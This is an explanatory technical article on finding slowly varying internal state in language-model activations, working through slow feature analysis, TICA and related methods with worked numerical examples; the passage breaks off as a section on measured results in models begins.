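# Extracting slowly varying internal state from neural network activations

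## What does it mean for part of a network's internal state to vary slowly?

A neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text or an audio recording, produces a new set of internal numbers, called activations, at every step. Some of the information in them concerns only the current input and is gone one step later, while some concerns a condition that lasts for hundreds of steps, such as the subject of the text. Several families of methods try to extract the lasting part. One of the oldest, slow feature analysis (SFA), looks for the outputs that change least from one step to the next. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) proposed it in *Slow feature analysis* as a way to learn invariant features from signals that vary in time. Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models, which predict text one piece at a time.

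*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between fast and slow variation with the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." It begins with a capitalised noun, a verb and an article, and word identity and grammatical role continue to change at almost every word. The topic (plant biology), language, author and impersonal textbook register stay the same throughout. If a pupil then writes "ok but why are leaves green then", the speaker and register change, but the topic and language do not. Slowly varying state therefore includes several conditions that last for different lengths of time, so a method that separates slow from fast has to handle a range of speeds.

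### Layers and positions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the usual design for such models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, sets out, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within each position. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, for the vector $x$ at layer $\ell$,

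$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(x^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for whatever the layer computes (its attention block also draws on the vectors at earlier positions). The running total at each position is the residual stream. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) describes it as a representation that the residual connections refine incrementally. It has 768 coordinates in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

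One can follow these vectors along two axes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use "vertical" for the path of a single token up through the layers, and "horizontal" for the path of the newest token's vector at one fixed layer as the text grows. Much of the literature on "dynamics" in transformers concerns the vertical path. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), for example, treats depth as time and each residual update as one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the last token of Wikipedia excerpts through 64 half-layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most coordinates correlate strongly from one half-layer to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. This shows how little each update alters the vector, but not whether anything persists across tokens, for instance from "Photosynthesis"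 to "energy". To find slowly varying state, researchers follow the horizontal path, fixing a layer and studying the activation trajectory $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ over the positions of a sequence.

*ControlJEPA* (2026) writes this trajectory as a system driven by its input, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_{t+1})$, where $u_{t+1}$ is the next token. This form fits recurrent networks, which pass one state vector from step to step, better than it fits transformers. A transformer computes a new vector at each position from the current token and, through attention, all earlier ones. Jaca and colleagues therefore take the whole window of vectors as the state, then single out the newest vector. If a component looks steady over 200 positions, the transformer has recomputed it at each one.

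### Variance, lag and timescale

Choose one weight for each coordinate, collect the weights in a vector $w$, and form $y_t = w^\top x_t$. This gives a single number per position, a signal, and $w$ is its reading direction. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over positions and texts, and $\mu$ for a mean. The variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_t-\mu_y)^2\big]$$

measures how far the signal strays from its mean. The covariance of two signals, $\mathrm{Cov}(y,z) = \mathbb{E}[(y_t-\mu_y)(z_t-\mu_z)]$, is positive when both tend to lie above their means at the same time and zero when no linear relation connects them. The covariances of every pair of coordinates fill a matrix, $C_0 = \mathbb{E}[(x_t-\mu)(x_t-\mu)^\top]$.

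None of these quantities depends on the order of the positions. Order enters with the lag $\tau$, the number of positions between two activations that one compares. The lagged covariance matrix is $C_\tau = \mathbb{E}[(x_t-\mu)(x_{t+\tau}-\mu)^\top]$, and the autocorrelation of a single signal is

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_t,\, y_{t+\tau})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The autocorrelation $\rho(\tau)$ of a signal equals 1 at lag 0. For the signal "this text is about plants" it stays high over many lags. For "this token is an article" it drops slightly below 0 at lag 1, since two articles rarely appear side by side. The timescale of a signal is the lag at which its autocorrelation has fallen below a stated threshold, often $1/e \approx 0.37$. If $\rho(\tau) = \lambda^\tau$, then $\lambda = 0.9$ gives a timescale of 10 positions and $\lambda = 0.99$ gives 100. With a threshold of 0.1, the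 same two signals have timescales of 22 and 230, so a timescale is hard to interpret without its threshold.

A whole layer can have an autocorrelation too. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) centre the activations, scale them so that their average squared length is 1, and take the average dot product between the vectors at two positions a lag $\tau$ apart. This average is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the lagged covariance matrix. It takes little compute and needs no choice of direction, but Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a variable contributes only if the network encodes it along aligned directions at both positions. A code that changes orientation as the text proceeds would show up only in the full matrix.

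All these averages depend on assumptions. Pooling early and late positions assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistics do not depend on position. Using one long text in place of many assumes temporal mixing, meaning that the influence of the starting point fades over time.

Two standard operations on $C_0$ recur throughout the field. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, the eigenvectors in

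$$C_0 v_k = \sigma_k^2 v_k,$$

and ranks them by the share of the total variance that each explains, $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. PCA is indifferent to time: shuffle the positions and the components stay the same. A large fast signal will outrank a small slow one. Whitening removes the differences in size. It replaces each activation by

$$z_t = C_0^{-1/2}(x_t - \mu),$$

whose covariance matrix is the identity, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. What still distinguishes one direction from another, as far as second-order statistics go, is its behaviour over time. The price is that whitening magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, noise included, and it works only if $C_0$ is invertible.

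### Many signals in one vector

Most of the methods share a picture of how an activation comes about:

$$x_t = A\,s_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is a list of underlying signals at position $t$, some slow and others fast, $A$ is a fixed matrix, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Column $i$ of $A$ is the direction along which signal $i$ enters the activation, called its writing direction. Linear mixing is the assumption that the same $A$ applies everywhere.

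Reading and writing directions usually differ because a good reading direction has to cancel the other signals, so it depends on the writing directions of all the signals. For example, suppose a slow topic signal $s_1$ has the writing direction $(1,0)$ and a fast grammatical signal $s_2$ has the writing direction $(1,1)$. The activation is then $(s_1+s_2,\; s_2)$. Projecting it onto the topic's writing direction gives $s_1+s_2$, which still contains the fast signal, whereas the weights $(1,-1)$ give $s_1$ exactly.

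The published versions of the picture vary in strictness. Cagnetta and Acevedo let the matrix $A$ depend on the position. Bhalla and colleagues do not start by assuming linearity. They posit high-level and low-level variables that an invertible map turns into the activation, and they require the high-level ones to stay approximately the same throughout a sequence. That requirement suits a held state, such as the topic of an encyclopedia article, better than a live variable, which the network must update as the passage proceeds. In a transcript of a board game, for example, the position of the pieces lasts from move to move, but each move alters it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier findings that language models encode such board states.

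A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the additive picture with many more signals than coordinates, of which only a few are active at any one time. It computes a list of feature activations $f_t = g(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x_t + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, where $g$ sets most entries to zero, and rebuilds the original vector as

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f_t + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat{x}_t$ as close as possible to $x_t$ while limiting how many features may be active. The rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ act as reading directions and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as writing directions. Luo and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 features with an average budget of 20 active features per token. A standard SAE encodes each position separately, and no term in its training objective connects $f_t$ with $f_{t-1}$.

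### Small steps, predictability, slow decay

"Slow" has at least three technical meanings in this literature, and they do not always favour the same signal.

The most literal is that the signal changes little per step. Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, state the task of SFA in this form: find functions of the input whose outputs minimise the mean squared change, which for discrete steps is

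$$\Delta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2\big],$$

subject to zero mean, unit variance and no correlation between outputs. Each condition closes a loophole. Without unit variance a constant would win, and without decorrelation the same signal could fill every output. The functions must also be instantaneous, so a method cannot manufacture slowness by averaging over neighbouring positions. For a signal that meets the conditions, $\Delta(y) = 2(1-\rho(1))$, which runs from 0 for a signal that never changes, through 2 for one without memory, to 4 for one that flips its sign at every step. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) swaps the single step for a lag of the researcher's choosing. Compare the "state continuity" measure in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), the average distance between successive hidden vectors of the final layer. It has no variance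 condition, so halving the size of all the activations would make the trajectory look twice as smooth.

Slow can also mean predictable from the past. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) splits each activation into a part that the preceding context predicts and a remainder that holds the new information, and treats the predictable part as the slow-moving one.

The remaining definition comes from dynamical systems. Suppose that the trajectory obeys $x_{t+1} = Mx_t + \text{input}$ for some matrix $M$, and that $w^\top M = \lambda w^\top$. Then whatever the signal $w^\top x_t$ holds now shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, and after $\tau$ steps a share $\lambda^\tau$ is left. Such a direction belongs to a mode of the dynamics, which is slow when the magnitude of $\lambda$ is close to 1. Luo and colleagues build the same kind of decay into an SAE by giving each feature $j$ a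 state

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t},$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's activation on the current token and training sets $\lambda_j$.

Creutzig and Sprekeler found that minimizing step size and maximizing predictability yield the same set of directions for Gaussian signals, linear functions, one-step prediction and statistics that are the same forwards and backwards in time, though the two criteria can rank those directions differently. For a unit-variance signal with lag-1 autocorrelation $\rho(1)$, the mean squared step is $2(1-\rho(1))$, and the share of variance that the neighbouring step leaves unexplained is $1-\rho(1)^2$. When $\rho(1)=0.9$, these values are 0.2 and 0.19, so the signal is slow and predictable. When $\rho(1)=-0.9$, the signal nearly reverses itself at each step and the values are 3.8 and 0.19, so it is just as predictable but changes about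 as fast as a signal can. Creutzig and Sprekeler expect this discrepancy to disappear in continuous time, but text comes in discrete tokens. One-step criteria can also miss predictability that depends on more than one past value. The repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of zero, so no one-step linear criterion can distinguish it from noise, although two past values determine the next one completely.

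Gorgan Mohammadi (2024) notes in *Learning predictable factors from sequences* that in speech, the speaker's identity changes slowly, while phonemes, the individual speech sounds, change rapidly but predictably. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, a network trained with a slowness objective learned representations useful for classifying speakers but not phonemes. A network with a dedicated predictor learned representations useful for both. If the goal is to extract only the slowly varying state, the phoneme information in the second network's representations would be unwanted.

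Slow decay and small steps can each occur without the other, because a mode describes how the system responds to input, while the measured signal also depends on the input itself. Suppose a signal copies some property of the current token, so $\lambda = 0$. In a botany chapter where token after token has the property, the signal will be steady even though the system retains nothing. If a mode with $\lambda = 0.95$ receives an input that alternates between +1 and −1, then once the effect of the starting state has faded, the signal also flips sign at every step, which is as fast as it can vary. This matters particularly for transformers, because the rule $x_{t+1} = Mx_t + \text{input}$ is a model that the researcher fits to the trajectory, and the network itself does not carry $x_t$ forward in that way.

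### Why separate them, and why a probe is not enough

Researchers look for slowly varying state because it is often the part they care about. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the most useful insights concern what a text means to the model or what state the model is operating in, whereas SAE features often mark things like "The" at the start of a sentence. Luo and colleagues name topic, style and task state as context that token-by-token encoding obscures. They also have in mind monitoring for prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in the material a model processes. A monitor would benefit from a signal that stays active long after the planted words have passed.

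If the state of interest is already known, a simpler tool is a supervised probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to predict a property such as the subject of an exam question or the part of speech of a word. Bhalla and colleagues train such probes on both raw activations and SAE features to test what each contains. But a probe can only detect properties that someone has thought of and labelled. Its accuracy also doesn't show that a state persists, because a probe for "biology" may succeed on each token separately, by detecting "chlorophyll" at one token and "leaf" at another.

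Ranking features by slowness reverses the procedure by finding candidates first and naming them afterwards. Luo and colleagues found that a linear probe on the slowest features of their SAE, chosen without labels, predicts the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen with subject labels. This result is encouraging but partial, because the probe still learned from labels and they already knew to look for the subject. Cagnetta and Acevedo's autocorrelation uses even less supervision. It shows that some encoded variable persists in the raw activations, but not which one. Identifying the variable still requires labels, or a person who compares the passages where the signal is high with those where it is low.

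## How does a linear method find the slowest directions?

Once a layer's autocorrelation shows that some signal persists, SFA can find the weights that extract it. Linear SFA estimates two matrices from the activation trajectory and solves an eigenvalue problem, with no labels or iterative training. TICA leads to nearly the same calculation from a different starting point. With two signals, the calculation can be done by hand.

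### Two signals in two coordinates

Let $s$ and $f$ be independent signals, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The slow one, $s$, has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, and the fast one, $f$, has 0.2. One might think of $s$ as the topic of a text and of $f$ as a grammatical property of the current word. A layer with only two coordinates mixes them:

$$x_1 = s + 3f, \qquad x_2 = f.$$

An analyst observes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and knows nothing about the signals behind them. Given enough data, the analyst's estimates of the covariance matrix and the lagged covariance matrix at lag one will approach

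$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.75 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, the top-left entry of $C_0$ is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, and the top-left entry of $C_1$ is $0.95 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.75$.

PCA uses only $C_0$ and separates the slow signal poorly. Its first component has the direction $(0.957, 0.290)$ and holds 99% of the variance. In terms of the underlying signals, this component is $0.957s + 3.161f$, so only about 8% of its variance comes from $s$. The second component is mostly slow signal, but an analyst looking for the main structure would probably discard it.

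Klus, Nüske and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation*, illustrate the same failure with a simulated process that stays in one of two clusters for a long time before jumping to the other. TICA finds the direction of the jumps, but PCA finds a different direction.

### What SFA minimises, and under which constraints

Wiskott and Sejnowski minimise the average squared time derivative of an output, which for discrete positions becomes the mean squared step. For a linear output $y_t = w^\top(x_t - \mu)$ it is

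$$\Delta(y) = w^\top D\, w, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_{t+1}-x_t)(x_{t+1}-x_t)^\top\big].$$

In the example $D$ has the rows $(14.5,\ 4.8)$ and $(4.8,\ 1.6)$.

Every linear output of the two coordinates is some combination $y = as + bf$, with $a = w_1$ and $b = 3w_1 + w_2$. The mean squared step, $2(1-\rho(1))$, is 0.1 for $s$ and 1.6 for $f$. Since the two are independent,

$$\Delta(y) = 0.1a^2 + 1.6b^2.$$

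Without a constraint, this expression is smallest at $a = b = 0$, where the output is always zero. The unit-variance constraint, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, rules out that solution and reduces the objective to $\Delta = 0.1 + 1.5b^2$. The minimum is now at $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, which gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -3$, so the output $x_1 - 3x_2$ is exactly $s$.

The functions that SFA considers may include a constant, so the zero-mean constraint is needed to exclude the output $y = 1$. Without it, this output would be allowed, since its average $y^2$ is 1, and it would have $\Delta = 0$. The decorrelation constraint determines the second output. For $a's + b'f$ to be uncorrelated with $s$, $a'$ must be 0, which leaves only $f$.

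The constraints don't determine the sign of the weights. The weights $(-1, 3)$ meet every condition as well as $(1, -3)$ do, so we can't tell what a high value of a slow output means without looking at the passages where it occurs.

### The eigenvalue problem

That solution relied on knowing $s$ and $f$. In practice one has only the matrices, and has to minimise $w^\top D w$ subject to $w^\top C_0 w = 1$. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint and setting the gradient to zero gives

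$$D\,w = \eta\, C_0\, w.$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which has a second matrix in place of the identity. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that $\eta$ equals $\Delta(y)$. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is therefore the slowest reading direction, the next smallest gives the next slowest, and so on through all $d$ coordinates. Because both matrices are symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues satisfy $w_i^\top C_0 w_j = 0$, so their outputs are automatically uncorrelated.

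Wiskott and Sejnowski reach the solution in two stages, and their route makes the geometry easier to see. They whiten the data first. In the example, whitening gives

$$z_1 = \frac{2s + 3f}{\sqrt{13}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-3s + 2f}{\sqrt{13}}.$$

These whitened coordinates are the original signals rotated by an unknown angle, because whitening has removed the unequal scaling and the correlation between the coordinates. Any set of perpendicular unit-length directions in the whitened space satisfies all three constraints, so we only need to find the directions in which the steps $z_{t+1} - z_t$ vary least. These are the principal components of the steps with the smallest eigenvalues. Here the slowest direction is $(2,-3)/\sqrt{13}$, with eigenvalue 0.1. Multiplying it by $C_0^{-1/2}$ gives the direction $(1,-3)$ in the original coordinates.

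Linear SFA finds the global optimum in one pass, whereas a neural network trained on the same objective could stop in a poor local solution. Linear SFA is limited only by the accuracy of the two matrices and by its restriction to weighted sums.

### TICA, and why it gives the same answer at lag one

TICA comes from a different problem. Two people speak at once, two microphones record different mixtures of their voices, and one wants the separate voices back. Molgedey and Schuster proposed in 1994 to use the correlations between a recording and a delayed copy of itself, and the method later became a standard tool for simulations of proteins. It looks for uncorrelated outputs with the highest autocorrelation at a chosen lag $\tau$. Maximising $w^\top C_\tau w$ subject to $w^\top C_0 w = 1$ leads, by the same Lagrange argument (for a symmetric $C_\tau$), to

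$$C_\tau\, w = \lambda\, C_0\, w,$$

where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the autocorrelation of the output at lag $\tau$. The example takes two multiplications to check. $C_1$ times $(1,-3)$ is $(0.95, 0)$, and $C_0$ times $(1,-3)$ is $(1, 0)$, so $\lambda = 0.95$. The other solution is $(0,1)$ with $\lambda = 0.2$, which reads out $f$.

The match with SFA follows from expanding the square in $D$. If the data are stationary, activations at $t$ and at $t+1$ have the same covariance matrix, and

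$$D = 2C_0 - C_1 - C_1^\top.$$

When $C_1$ is symmetric, substituting this formula for $D$ into the SFA equation gives the TICA equation with $\lambda = 1 - \eta/2$. The two equations have the same eigenvectors in reverse order, so the direction with the smallest step size has the largest autocorrelation. In the example, the step sizes 0.1 and 1.6 correspond to autocorrelations of $1 - 0.1/2 = 0.95$ and $1 - 1.6/2 = 0.2$. If the variance of the activations grows or shrinks along the sequence, the formula for $D$ no longer holds and the two methods can find different directions.

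Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, proved this equivalence and found it surprising, since one method seeks slowness and the other statistical independence. In TICA, independence concerns relationships across time as well as at a single moment. For example, a stream of white noise and a copy of it delayed by a few steps are uncorrelated at any single moment, and only their delayed correlations show that one is a copy of the other. TICA therefore looks for a rotation of the whitened data that makes the lagged covariance matrix diagonal, so that the outputs' delayed correlations with one another are all zero.

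The two goals coincide because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared entries of the lagged correlation matrix. The whitened coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ have autocorrelations of 0.431 and 0.719, and the cross-correlation is −0.346 in both off-diagonal positions, so the squares add up to 0.9425. For $s$ and $f$, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the sum is $0.95^2 + 0.2^2$, which is also 0.9425. Reducing the cross-correlations to zero therefore pushes the autocorrelations as far apart as possible. The sum of the autocorrelations also stays fixed, at 1.15, so isolating the slowest signal isolates the fastest one too. The independence criterion doesn't order the outputs, so they have to be sorted by autocorrelation afterwards. The sorting has to use the signed values, because a signal that flips at every step also has a large squared autocorrelation.

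### From eigenvalues to timescales

An eigenvalue of 0.95 at lag 1 and one of 0.6 at lag 10 describe almost the same persistence, so it helps to convert them to a common unit. If an autocorrelation decays geometrically, $\lambda(\tau) = e^{-\tau/t}$, then

$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda(\tau)}.$$

This $t$ is the implied timescale, which corresponds to a threshold of $1/e$. For $s$ it is $-1/\ln 0.95 \approx 19.5$ steps, and for $f$ it is about 0.6 steps.

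If a signal's autocorrelation decays geometrically, its estimated timescale should not depend on the lag. At lag 10, $s$ has an autocorrelation of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$, and the formula again gives 19.5 steps. Comparing lags is a useful check because the estimate changes with lag when a direction mixes fast and slow signals. For example, if both signals decay geometrically, applying the formula to the first principal component, which is 8% $s$, gives a timescale of 0.75 steps at lag 1, 3.3 at lag 10, 9.9 at lag 50 and 13.1 at lag 100. The estimate rises towards 19.5 as the fast signal's autocorrelation dies away and only the slow signal still correlates with its past.

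Any unit-variance mixture $as + bf$ has the autocorrelation $0.95a^2 + 0.2b^2$, a weighted average that cannot exceed 0.95, so it never overestimates the autocorrelation of $s$. *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets* (Chen, Sidky and Ferguson, 2019) gives the general version of this bound. For systems in equilibrium whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, no candidate output can have a higher autocorrelation than the slowest true mode. The bound applies to exact averages, so an estimate from limited data can exceed it, and in high dimension it often will.

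Klus and colleagues applied TICA to 16 backbone angles of a small peptide, simulated for 3 microseconds, and plotted the implied timescales against the lag. After they sorted the TICA outputs into 50 discrete states, the estimated timescales levelled off from a lag of 4 nanoseconds, and they adopted that lag. Researchers in molecular simulation treat such a plateau as a standard test of a model.

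The timescale formula needs a positive eigenvalue. Klus and colleagues use the absolute value $|\lambda|$, which gives an alternating signal with $\lambda = -0.9$ the same timescale, 9.5 steps, as a persistent signal with $\lambda = 0.9$. Chen and colleagues treat negative eigenvalues in molecular data as a sign that the data or the model cannot resolve the slow modes. In text, negative eigenvalues may be real, since words of some kinds seldom follow others of the same kind, but they do not belong in a list of slow components.

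### Symmetrised and multi-lag versions

In the example, $C_1$ is symmetric because $s$ and $f$ are independent at all lags. A matrix estimated from finite data is almost never symmetric, and an asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which can't be interpreted directly as autocorrelations. Most implementations therefore replace $C_\tau$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(C_\tau + C_\tau^\top)$. This amounts to analyzing the data together with a time-reversed copy.

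Husic and Noé (2019), in *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates*, state the method's assumption that the process looks equally plausible forwards and backwards in time. Written text violates this assumption, since an article comes before its noun far more often than after it. It is less clear whether this matters for the slow components, because a topic that lasts 200 words lasts just as long when the text is read backwards.

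Symmetrisation hides one kind of structure. Blaschke and colleagues give the example of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$, which depend on each other completely. The correlation of the sine with the later cosine is exactly opposite to that of the cosine with the later sine, so the two cancel in the symmetrised matrix and the signals appear independent. If such a pair completes a cycle every 100 positions, each member has an autocorrelation of 0.998 at lag 1, 0 at lag 25 and −1 at lag 50. The pair's current values always determine its later ones, but a symmetrised analysis at lag 25 would rank the pair with the noise.

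The variational approach to Markov processes (VAMP) does not assume reversibility. As Husic and Noé explain, it whitens the earlier and later activations separately, each with its own covariance matrix, and takes the singular value decomposition of the lagged covariance between them. This gives one set of weights for the earlier activations and another for the later ones. When the data are reversible, VAMP reduces to TICA. But singular values cannot be negative, so VAMP ranks an alternating signal as highly as a persistent one.

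Using several lags together makes the estimate steadier, and Blaschke and colleagues examine two ways to do it. One is joint diagonalisation, which looks for a single rotation that makes the lagged matrices at lags $1, 2, \dots, T$ as nearly diagonal as possible, with a weight for each lag. It works well for separating mixed signals but is less suited to finding slow ones. A fast signal that flips sign at every step still has an autocorrelation of exactly 1 at lag 2, and the objective pushes a component in opposite directions if its autocorrelation is negative at one lag and positive at another.

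The alternative is to add up the lagged matrices first, $\sum_\tau \kappa_\tau C_\tau$, and then diagonalise the resulting matrix. This favours an output that correlates with a weighted average of its next $T$ values. Blaschke and colleagues suggest weights $\kappa_\tau$ that decay exponentially. If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, averaging them with equal weights over lags 1 to 10 gives 0.76 for $s$ and 0.025 for $f$. The slow signal then scores about thirty times as high as the fast one, compared with under five times at lag 1. Lags longer than any signal's memory contribute only noise, so the window should exclude them.

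### Reading directions and writing directions

The method returned the weights $(1,-3)$ for the slow signal, which are the reading direction for $s$. The writing direction is $(1,0)$, because the activation moves by $(1,0)$ when $s$ rises by one unit and $f$ stays fixed. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so they are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, and it would be a mistake to call $(1,-3)$ "the direction of $s$" in the layer.

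The largest weight in the reading direction falls on $x_2$, a coordinate that contains no trace of $s$. It is there to cancel $f$. The primary source for this distinction comes from neuroscience. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned researchers against treating the weights of a decoder as a map of where in the brain a signal arises, because a decoder can put heavy weight on a sensor that picks up nothing but noise. They also showed how to convert one kind of vector into the other. For a single output that is uncorrelated with the remaining signals, the writing direction is

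$$a = \frac{C_0\, w}{w^\top C_0\, w}.$$

The vector $a$ holds the coefficients from regressing each coordinate on the extracted signal. In the example, $C_0(1,-3)^\top = (1,0)^\top$ and the denominator is 1, so the formula returns the writing direction exactly. The condition is easy to meet in theory, because SFA and TICA make their outputs uncorrelated by construction. The difference between reading and writing directions is easy to miss with PCA, because its directions are perpendicular and each one serves for both.

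The difference has consequences as soon as someone tries to remove the slow signal from the activations. Projecting out the reading direction means subtracting from each activation its component along $(1,-3)$. That component is $\tfrac{s}{10}(1,-3)$, and the subtraction leaves

$$\big(0.9s + 3f,\ \ 0.3s + f\big) = \tfrac{1}{10}\,(3s + 10f)\,(3,1).$$

Both coordinates still vary with $s$, which accounts for about 8% of the remaining variance, even though the weights $(1,-3)$ now return zero at every position. A check that used only those weights would miss this. Projecting out the writing direction instead deletes the first coordinate and leaves $(0, f)$, which contains no $s$.

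A gentler operation subtracts $a\,(w^\top x)$, which leaves $(3f, f)$, exactly what the layer would have contained if $s$ had been zero. The choice of vector also matters when adding a signal. Moving the activation by one unit along $(1,0)$ raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $f$ unchanged. Moving it by $(1,-3)$ lowers $f$ by 3 and raises the extracted value of $s$ by 10, and the layer may then hold a combination that never occurs in ordinary text.

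Some methods, such as dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), give the writing directions directly. DMD fits the matrix $M$ that best predicts $x_{t+\tau}$ from $x_t$, and its modes are the right eigenvectors of $M$. Klus and colleagues show that $M$ is the transpose of the matrix whose eigenvectors TICA computes, so TICA's reading directions are the left eigenvectors of $M$. For the two-signal layer, $M$ has the rows $(0.95, -2.25)$ and $(0, 0.2)$, and its right eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, the two columns of the mixing matrix.

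### When a weighted sum is not enough

Wiskott and Sejnowski conceived SFA as a nonlinear method. In their example, a point moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. If $h$ is the height of the parabola, then $x_2 = x_1^2 + h$, and no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ isolates $h$. They therefore add the products $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ as extra coordinates. In this five-dimensional space, $h = x_2 - x_1^2$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so whitening followed by the eigenvalue step finds it.

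The expansion soon becomes too large to compute. Adding all second-degree products to a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates gives about 8.4 million features, whose covariance matrix has some 70 trillion entries. Wiskott and Sejnowski handled large inputs by stacking small SFA modules in a hierarchy. Kernel TICA uses similarities between pairs of data points without writing out the expansion, but Chen and colleagues note that its memory use grows with the square of the number of points and its computing time with the cube, and that the results depend heavily on the kernel settings. They instead train a neural network to produce the nonlinear features and apply the same variational principle to its outputs. Training brings back random variation between runs. Over 100 runs on a small molecule, their network recovered the correct slow modes 70% of the time, compared with 29% for an earlier design.

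The linear version is still appealing for activations because linear mixing is a common working assumption and a single reading direction is much easier to inspect than a trained network.

### Lag, regularisation and number of components

An analyst who runs SFA or TICA on a real layer has three settings to choose, and each can change the answer.

Which directions count as slow depends on the lag. In the example, the two signals have autocorrelations of 0.95 and 0.2 at lag 1, and 0.6 and practically zero at lag 10. At lag 100, even the slow signal's autocorrelation is only 0.006. A longer lag separates slow from fast more cleanly until the slow signal's autocorrelation falls below the sampling error. With 10,000 positions of white noise, the estimated autocorrelation is typically off from zero by about 0.01, so a sample of that size would not reveal the slow signal at lag 100. Text length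 also limits the lag, because a 512-token passage has only 112 pairs of positions that are 400 apart. Repeating the analysis at several lags and looking for a plateau in the implied timescales helps guard against a poor choice of lag.

Regularisation limits how far whitening can magnify noise, a serious risk in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, where $C_0$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. A common remedy adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry, which restrains the weights on low-variance directions. In the example, that is where the slow signal is. The smaller eigenvalue of $C_0$ is only 0.09, and the outcome depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with it:

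| $\varepsilon$ | Weights returned | Share of the output's variance that is $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | 100% |
| 0.01 | (1, −2.96) | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | (1, −2.57) | 85% |
| 1 | (1, −0.56) | 14% |

Running PCA first and keeping only the components that hold 99% of the variance has an even stronger effect. It leaves one component, which is 8% $s$, and no later step can recover the others. With too little regularisation, however, the method can combine noise into an output that looks slow. An analyst can choose $\varepsilon$ by fitting the weights on some texts and measuring the autocorrelation of the outputs on others.

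To choose how many of the ranked components to keep, Klus and colleagues use a rule from molecular simulation that keeps the smallest number whose squared eigenvalues add up to at least 95% of the total. In the example, the slow signal alone accounts for 95.8%, so the rule keeps one component. The rule may work poorly for wide layers because it would keep many fast components. For example, 4,000 directions with an autocorrelation of 0.05 contribute about as much to the total as eleven directions with 0.95. A longer lag reduces the fast components' share of the total.

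Keeping only the top component is also risky because it may be an artefact. Husic and Noé analysed a simulation of the protein villin that folds and unfolds 34 times. The slowest TICA component tracked a rare misfolded shape that they regard as an artefact, and most of the folding appeared in the second. The method also can't fully separate slow signals that are correlated with each other, because its outputs must be uncorrelated. If legal texts in a corpus are also the formal ones, no pair of outputs can match topic and register exactly, and at least one will mix the two.

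## What slow structure has been measured in language models?

Unlike those of the two-signal layer, the underlying signals of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers have to measure slowness in several ways and compare the results with controls. The earliest of these studies followed single coordinates of a layer, called neurons or units, along the text rather than searching for directions.

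### Filters and word swaps

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, worked with BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in masked words. They treated the values of one neuron over $N = 512$ tokens as a signal and rewrote it as a sum of cosine waves, using the discrete cosine transform:

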